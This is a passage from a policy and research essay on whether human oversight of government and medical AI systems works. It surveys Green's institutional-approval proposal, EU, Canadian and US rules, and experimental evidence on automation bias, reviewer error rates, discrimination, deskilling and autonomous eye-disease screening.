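Many systems that fall just outside the Article 5 bans, such as emotion recognition used by police, count as high-risk, so the postponed human oversight requirements will eventually apply to them.

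## The case for oversight by institutions

Lawmakers who decide not to ban a risky system often require human oversight instead, as the EU has done with emotion recognition in policing. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this compromise protects people much less than it seems to. He wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. A public agency would have to show that its system works and that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. It would then need public approval before using the system.

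### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were policy guidance. The other ten dealt with two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. One gives judges scores to use in criminal cases, and the other helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate.

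Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, many modeled on Article 22 of the GDPR. Green objects that these restrictions miss the cases people protest about. In criminal courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restrictions change nothing there.

Fourteen documents stress that officials must have discretion to override the system. Green finds that officials often have this discretion and use it badly. Police in London accepted far more face-recognition matches than were correct. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

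The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word precisely. Together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes cases can already disagree, and that this has not improved their decisions. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust a wrong answer more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

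He reports one encouraging exception, in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence suggests that human review is unreliable but does not always fail. This is a good reason to require each agency to test its own reviewers.

### False reassurance

Green also argues that officials use the promise of human review to justify systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. A useless safeguard can therefore do more harm than wasting staff time if people believe it works.

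In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was accurate enough and whether an algorithm should influence a sentence at all.

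Like the EDPS, Green thinks an agency should improve or abandon a system that its staff must often override. He also argues, as supporters of bans do, that an unjust use of a system would remain unjust even with perfect review.

Green has less evidence for this charge than for the claim that reviewers miss errors. He relies on what courts and agencies have said in defence of their systems, and does not compare places that require human review with similar places that don't. Some authorities might have adopted the same systems without a reviewer. But in *Loomis* the court made discretion a condition of using the score, so at least in that case the promise of human judgement helped get a doubtful tool accepted.

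### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator nearest a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

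Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the three companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use a tool with known weaknesses on Black faces in a city where most residents are Black.

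The detective could still have checked the match. Green does not want operators to escape all responsibility, but he thinks how much they bear should depend on what their employer could reasonably expect of them. This suggests that before an agency punishes a reviewer for missing an error, it should have to produce its evidence that reviewers can catch such errors.

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" itself helps hide who has control. It fits a remote-controlled machine, whose operator receives sensor readings and sends commands back. A benefit decision has no such loop. People also say they are "in the loop" when a colleague keeps them informed, so the phrase can suggest that someone who only receives information has control.

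In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns American policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgement. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff still notice failures after using a system repeatedly. This matters for Green's proposal because reviewers who pass a test before launch may become less alert after months with a system that is usually right.

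### One fraud system in two stages

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 100,000 households, of which 1,000 claim it fraudulently. A company offers software that would flag 5,000 households, including 700 of the fraudulent ones. The company can truthfully say that the software finds 14 times as many fraudulent households as picking 5,000 at random, which would find about 50, and a critic can reply, also truthfully, that 86 per cent of the flagged households are honest.

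In Green's first stage, the benefits office must justify the system in writing. It begins with "red lines", uses that no amount of accuracy would excuse. Looking for fraud probably does not cross one, though a score based on claimants' ethnicity might. The office then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Green combines the two as follows:

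| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

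Software might compare a household's declared income with its tax records, since this needs little discretion. But it should not accuse the household of fraud, because deciding whether a mismatch is fraud or an honest mistake needs a lot of discretion.

To show that the software is trustworthy, the office needs rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness, and access to its code, training data and development history. It would also have to investigate a random sample of households, because records of past investigations cover only those that officials already suspected. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten cases of fraud, too few to show how many the software misses. A sample of 10,000 would be expensive, which is a drawback of the proposal.

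The office must also decide what happens to flagged households. Stopping their payments at once would leave 4,300 honest households without their rent money, whereas if the office asked flagged households for a payslip, most would lose an hour. If the office proposes that an investigator check each flag before payments stop, Green would have it test the proposal in experiments, starting with members of the public because that is quicker, and then with real investigators.

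If investigators wrongly accuse 12 of 100 honest households without the score and 20 of 100 with it, the score has made their judgments worse. The office could have them record their own opinion before they see the score, then test again. If the second test also fails, the office should not give them the score. If it succeeds, the office still needs a plan to monitor how investigators use the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

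In the second stage, the office publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the office may use the fraud software. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at a public meeting before it votes. In this case, councillors might refuse the software, or approve it only if the office writes to each household before stopping any payments.

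Green suggests that state and federal agencies use "notice-and-comment", the procedure American agencies follow when they make regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and explains how its final rule takes account of them. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, although a court may review it.

Green would therefore allow some unsupervised use. He warns that too much human involvement could worsen the results when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion, such as renewing benefits for households whose records all match. His proposal conflicts with a general rule that a person must approve every serious decision.

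He also asks agencies to prove that reviewers catch errors but offers no similar proof that councils do. A councillor may understand error rates no better than a caseworker. But the council has to decide only once whether a system's benefits justify its errors, and it has time to call experts. An investigator has to find the errors in 5,000 files.

### How far existing rules go

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how and when they will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

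This resembles Green's first stage, but the body only has to describe its human oversight, not show that it works, and it does not have to wait for approval. The benefits office could start using the system once it had written that trained investigators would check every flag and had notified the authority.

The AI Omnibus also postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027. The legal text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, objects that companies now have a reason to sell systems before the deadline, since systems sold by then may avoid the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Public authorities have until August 2030 under a separate transitional rule.

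Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further in some respects. Federal departments must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before putting a system into service. Systems at the highest of the four impact levels also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. This approval requirement is the closest of these rules to Green's second stage, although ministers answer to voters only indirectly. But like the other policies Green examined, the 2021 version did not require an agency to test beforehand how well people and the algorithm worked together.

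In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Office gave agencies a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal, and told them to stop using systems that do not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and no outside body has to approve a system.

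Public registers show people which systems an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states that are strengthening their rules with inventories, impact assessments and human review. The AI Act creates an EU database, but the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that exceptions for policing, migration and border control limit what the public can see.

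Companies must also register a system that they judge not to be high-risk despite its sensitive use. According to EDRi, the 2026 amendments no longer require the public entry to include the company's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. The Regulation justifies the shorter entry as more proportionate. Even a full entry helps only people who look for it, and it does not give them the power to stop the system from being used.

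The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the EU signed in September 2024, requires governments to have measures to assess and reduce risks. FRA notes that the detailed method the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted that November is not binding. A country could therefore satisfy the convention without putting any system to a public vote.

### Paperwork, self-assessment and delay

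Critics of impact assessments expect agencies to fill in the forms and carry on as before. FRA's research gives them some support. Its 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in five EU countries found that none of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection and at technical, legal or business risks. Nobody interviewed about policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. The interviews show how unprepared organisations were, but they ended in early 2025, before the duty to carry out assessments applied, so they can't show whether the assessments work.

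EDRi worries about a shortcut in Article 27, which lets an organisation refer to its existing data-protection assessment where that already covers a point. A benefits office might have studied carefully who can read claimants' files but never asked whether claimants can challenge a stopped payment. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. Better forms could help, but they can still just produce better-looking paperwork. It would help more to require results that might embarrass the agency, such as how many honest households the software flagged and how many of those errors investigators caught. A regulator would need the power to reject an assessment that left them out.

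Agencies also have a reason to judge their own systems leniently, especially if they have already promised savings. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. The AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documents and in some cases ask for technical tests. Under the 2026 amendments, they get the documents through the market surveillance authority, and EDRi expects this to cause delays. Independent testing would be a stronger safeguard, provided that someone other than the agency chose the testers. Utah's licensing board, for example, chose the physician who oversees Nolla's reviews.

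Approval takes time, and delay can harm the people that approval is meant to protect. If a system could find 6,000 families who are each missing €200 a month in benefits, a six-month approval process would cost them €7.2 million in total. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses, but this system might well count as one. Lawmakers could set deadlines for decisions and use a shorter procedure for systems that can grant benefits but not refuse them. They could also let agencies make small updates without a new vote if they repeat the tests.

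In a public vote, people may also approve a harsh system that affects only an unpopular minority, and migrants often cannot vote at all. Green's red lines are meant to exclude the worst uses before a vote, but an agency that wants a system will be tempted to draw the lines loosely enough to allow it. Courts and legal bans would still have to protect people against the majority.

### Private firms

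The public doesn't vote on the software that a bank or a shop uses, but Article 27 applies to some private firms, including those that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and life and health insurers that assess risks or set prices. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among the areas where private firms may provide services of a public nature. However, the article applies only to the Act's list of sensitive uses, not to AI in regulated products, so it generally would not cover diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

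A public authority buying a system can make access to the code and test data a condition of the contract. If the seller objects that these are trade secrets, as SCHUFA did about its credit scores, the authority can refuse to buy. For ordinary marketing, public hearings would cost far more than the harm they prevented. For riskier private uses, a regulator could take the council's place and publish its reasons for approving a system. Utah's agreements with AI prescribers already work somewhat like this, though no elected body votes on them.

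## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The five views differ on values, but each also depends on a particular answer to at least one of four questions: whether reviewers catch errors, how well AI systems do without reviewers, whether people can see the harm and undo it, and who is responsible for it. For example, if reviewers miss most errors, a rule that a person must approve every serious decision protects people much less than it is meant to. The first question is the easiest to study, because an experimenter can plant an error and see which reviewers find it.

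### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias leads reviewers to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system did not flag. Suppose a program checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A physician might cancel a drug the patient needs because of a false alarm, or sign off on a dangerous combination because no warning appeared.

Problems that the software fails to flag are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for them. Sometimes the procedure makes them impossible to catch. In the earlier example of housing-benefit fraud, investigators who see only flagged files will never find the 300 fraudulent households that the software missed, however alert they are.

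Mental load increases the bias, according to a 2017 review cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), although the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Time pressure probably has a similar effect. At the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which the researchers think may explain why the gender balance of the recruiters' choices varied so much from month to month.

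Errors are also harder to catch when a system is usually right. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. The study did not involve AI, but someone checking a very accurate system is also looking for something rare. Kaya and Bogers describe an effect that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel" in a 2022 study of recruiters. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

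People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A reviewer who ignores good advice adds errors of her own, so an employer needs to know how many errors she adds as well as how many she catches.

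### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer checks every case. She corrects 40 per cent of the errors, or 20 cases, but she also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which introduces 19 new errors. The total falls from 50 errors to 49. At three minutes a case, the review takes 50 hours.

Her 2 per cent looks harmless beside her 40 per cent, but it applies to 19 times as many cases. In general, if the system makes *E* errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of them and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions, she reduces the number of errors only if:

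*c* × *E* > *w* × (1,000 − *E*)

With 50 errors, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The table shows the results at different rates, rounded to whole cases.

| AI errors in 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Cases repaired | Cases spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |
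| 50 | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 4 | 20 | 26 |

Whether a reviewer helps or does harm depends on how many errors the system makes. The same reviewer removes 64 errors when the system makes 200, but more than doubles the number when it makes only 10. The effect on good systems may be worse than the last row shows, because she will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer.

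Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but often they are not. In a system that renews prescriptions, correcting an error might spare a patient a dangerous drug, while introducing one might mean a patient has to take a phone call before getting his tablets. If a dangerous renewal is ten times as bad as an unnecessary call, a reviewer who stops 20 dangerous renewals and causes 19 unnecessary calls prevents 200 units of harm and causes 19, so her work is worthwhile. If she instead decides who loses a benefit, and she wrongly overturns decisions to keep paying, the errors she introduces may be worse than the ones she corrects.

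An employer therefore needs to know both rates, and a log of overrides reveals neither.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make results from different tasks comparable, it used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

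People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (*g* = +0.46).

One research team used the same design to compare people, AI and the two together on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. People who cannot recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when the AI has misjudged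 one.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). An average result from the combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of results from the stronger party alone.

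The later figure deserves some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that tested the AI alone, and the results varied greatly. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But the main finding matches the 2024 one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies that people had read themselves.

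Both analyses cover many ways of working with AI, not only reviewing its decisions. The 2024 analysis is closer to review, since a person made the final choice in more than 95 per cent of its systems. Neither analysis implies that an organisation should remove its staff. If the law or good sense rules out letting the AI act alone, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and people working with AI perform better than they do. The findings count mainly against the claim that adding a person to a strong system makes its decisions more accurate.

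### Doctors and language models

Physicians in one study similarly gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed cases better than they did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

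Later trials found that doctors can make better use of a model. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), several of the same researchers tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care. Those who used the model scored 6.5 points higher than those who did not, and about the same as the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. The clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent with it and 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

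The doctors improved, but neither of the 2025 trials showed that a doctor with the model did better than the model alone. However, both trials used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A doctor seeing a real patient may notice that the patient is short of breath or seems confused about his tablets. The trials leave out this part of the work, where doctors are most likely to have information the model lacks.

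They also measure average performance, whereas a reviewer matters most when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians in Pakistan responded to wrong advice between June and August 2025. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. One group received correct recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with planted errors for three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the results cover 44.

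Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the correct advice helped both groups equally on the other cases, the errors probably lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. Real systems may also make errors in fewer than half of cases, and rarer errors are harder to notice. But the physicians were trained, were not obliged to follow the model and knew they were in a study. Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, and awareness evidently did not protect these physicians very well.

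### Reviewers and discrimination

Lawmakers often expect human reviewers to stop a system from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well or repaid more.

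About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored both gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they were using, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

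The warning did not measurably change how closely people followed the advice. People who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led people to discriminate against women and against Italians.

These professionals often went against the AI's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion. People followed their own preferences about gender and nationality as much with an AI as without one, and so overrode the fair AI in ways that suited their biases.

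Frequent overrides therefore do not prove that a reviewer is catching errors well. In the thousand-case example, a reviewer who overturned 40 per cent of the AI's decisions, regardless of whether they were correct, would fix 20 errors and introduce 380 new ones.

The experiment also suggests that some reviewers notice a problem and let it pass. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions about when to override, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. The payments may also have discouraged participants from overriding the discriminatory AI, because it was slightly more accurate at predicting performance. A bank employee with a sales target faces a similar incentive. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI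 interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The Danish study by Kaya and Bogers found a better result in real recruiting. It covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, and a recruiter could look at the list or skip it and search the database herself. The researchers compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men, using a ratio in which 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear about a job.

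| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of being contacted, relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (if the portal had contacted its top candidates automatically) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The recruiters rejected poor recommendations and then searched for candidates the AI had not suggested. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they picked from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found through their own searches. Much of the improvement therefore came from these searches, which a reviewer with only an "approve" button cannot do.

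This is encouraging, but recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The jobs in the last two rows may therefore have differed from the start, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is small. The ratio also does not measure whether the candidates suited the job. The recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender in the search results, unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation in gender balance, which suggests that how the portal organised the work mattered more than which recruiter did it.

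A study of parole decisions shows how easily researchers can overestimate a safeguard. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or refuse parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The researchers made up the recommendations and balanced them to be no better than a coin toss.

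Accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions, although participants shown the chart were more often right when they refused parole. Participants agreed with the AI in 59 per cent of cases without the chart and 57 per cent with it, a negligible difference.

The study's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy for Black and for white prisoners. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points to 17 with AI advice, and to 11 when they added the chart. But gaps based on few decisions are often large by chance, just as four coin tosses give lopsided results more often than 16 do. If every participant were right 60 per cent of the time regardless of race, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers say they ruled this problem out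 with a simulation beforehand. Still, the gaps they found are so close to those expected from chance that the study is weak evidence that the chart made decisions fairer.

### Loss of skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse after working with AI for some time. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

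Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it, which would be 60 fewer patients in every 1,000.

The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors might instead have become less attentive when working without AI, which could be easier to reverse.

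If the effect is real, it weakens the case for human review, and most experiments would miss it because they last an hour or a day. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of errors in the first month might correct 25 per cent a year later. In the thousand-case example, she would then correct about 12 errors and still introduce 19. She would also be less able to take over if the system failed. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 results do not show how working with AI affects skills over time.

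But an unsupervised system would not preserve anyone's skill either. A hospital that wants doctors who can work without AI has to give them regular practice without it, whether or not they review AI output.

### Can better review solve the problem?

People who favour human decisions can reply that these experiments tested badly designed review, so they don't show how well good review would work. Human oversight does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives the example of drivers who took over when their autonomous cars got into danger. But it is easier to notice that a car is drifting towards a wall than that a credit score is wrong, so better review has to make hidden mistakes easier to see.

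One proposal is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that they don't simply adopt its answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their diagnosis first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's first scored 85 per cent, a difference that was not significant. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. This can reduce errors or add to them. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and judging first raises the share of those errors a reviewer corrects from 40 to 60 per cent but also raises the share of correct answers she overrides from 2 to 4 per cent, the total number of errors rises from 49 to 58. The reviewer must also do the whole task by hand, so the organisation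 saves little or no time by using AI.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model was wrong, but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, people could check the model's answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Giving reviewers time to investigate therefore does not guarantee that they will catch errors, because they can use it to find support for what they already believe.

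Evidence is mixed on whether better explanations help. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations did not solve the problem for the Joint Research Centre's reviewers, who could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine likewise reports that people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

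A reviewer might find a simple warning more useful than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a trial of such warnings with 72 physicians. According to the registration reproduced by DecenTrialz, the method tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and uses colours to show how confident it is in each case. The colours can direct physicians to the cases that need checking only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A colour showing high confidence in a wrong diagnosis would make the error harder to catch.

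Planted test cases also let an employer measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. If a benefits office planted 100 wrong decisions among the real ones and a group of reviewers caught 40, the group's true detection rate would probably be between 30 and 50 per cent. Planting correct decisions would show how often reviewers overturn them by mistake. Agencies would need such figures to follow Green's proposal that they test oversight before relying on it. Test cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, as the visual-search experiment suggests, but there is little direct evidence of this among people who review AI decisions. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases.

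The most promising change is probably to give reviewers fewer cases. Kaya and Bogers found that the candidates whom recruiters had considered most carefully were also the most balanced by gender, although this does not prove that the extra care was the cause. Reviewing fewer cases can also leave fewer errors. Suppose the system can pick out the 100 most doubtful of its 1,000 decisions, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer with the original rates repairs 12 cases and spoils about one, which leaves 39 errors. She reads a tenth of the cases and reduces errors by much more than if she had read them all. If the extra time lets her correct 70 per cent of the errors in those cases, only about 30 remain. The 20 errors among the other 900 decisions take effect without review, so the method depends on how well the system can identify its own doubtful cases.

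Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the participants had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A caseworker who reads the same file as the software has no such advantage, but with 30 minutes and a telephone she could gain one by asking the claimant why her declared income does not match her tax record.

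## How AI performs in healthcare without a clinician

The case for human review also depends on how well AI does when nobody checks it, because missed errors matter less if a system makes few errors. Medicine has the best evidence on this, but many trials cited in support of autonomous AI tested it alongside a clinician who read the same scan, watched the conversation or saw the patient afterwards. Such trials can show that an AI system is often right or saves time, but not what happens to patients when its answer is final. Utah's prescribing results have the same limit, because physicians reviewed every renewal.

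### Screening for diabetic eye disease

The clearest exception is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for the disease without a specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised.

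A primary-care staff member with about four hours' training takes four photographs of the patient's eyes. Within seconds, one algorithm checks whether the pictures are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. If not, it prompts the staff member to retake them. If the pictures are still poor, it recommends drops to widen the pupils. Other algorithms look for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combine them into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease get a referral to an eye specialist. The others return for another check, normally after a year.

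A specialist examines everyone the system flags before any treatment starts. The system's result is final only when it finds no disease, so its most dangerous mistake is to miss a case.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested 900 people at ten primary-care sites with an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. It compared the AI's results with those of an expert reading centre, which had better photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Of the 819 people with usable results from both, 198 had more than mild disease, and the AI found 173 of them.

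The test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, was 87.2 per cent in the trial after statistical adjustment. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, was 90.7 per cent. A patient can't tell from these figures alone how likely her result is to be right, because that also depends on how common the disease is. The table applies both figures to 1,000 patients at a clinic where the disease is as common as in the trial, and at one where it is much rarer.

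| Per 1,000 patients | 238 have the disease, as in the trial | 50 have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and referred | 208 | 44 |
| Ill but cleared | 30 | 6 |
| Healthy but referred | 71 | 88 |
| Healthy and cleared | 691 | 862 |
| Share of referred patients who are ill | 75% | 33% |

At the second clinic, two in three referrals are false alarms, although the software is the same. Ordinary clinics will probably see fewer cases than the trial did, because the researchers recruited extra participants with higher average blood sugar to have enough cases to study.

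Most of the missed cases were less serious. The system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. But it could not produce a result for 33 people because the quality of their images was too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Clinics therefore need another way to examine such patients.

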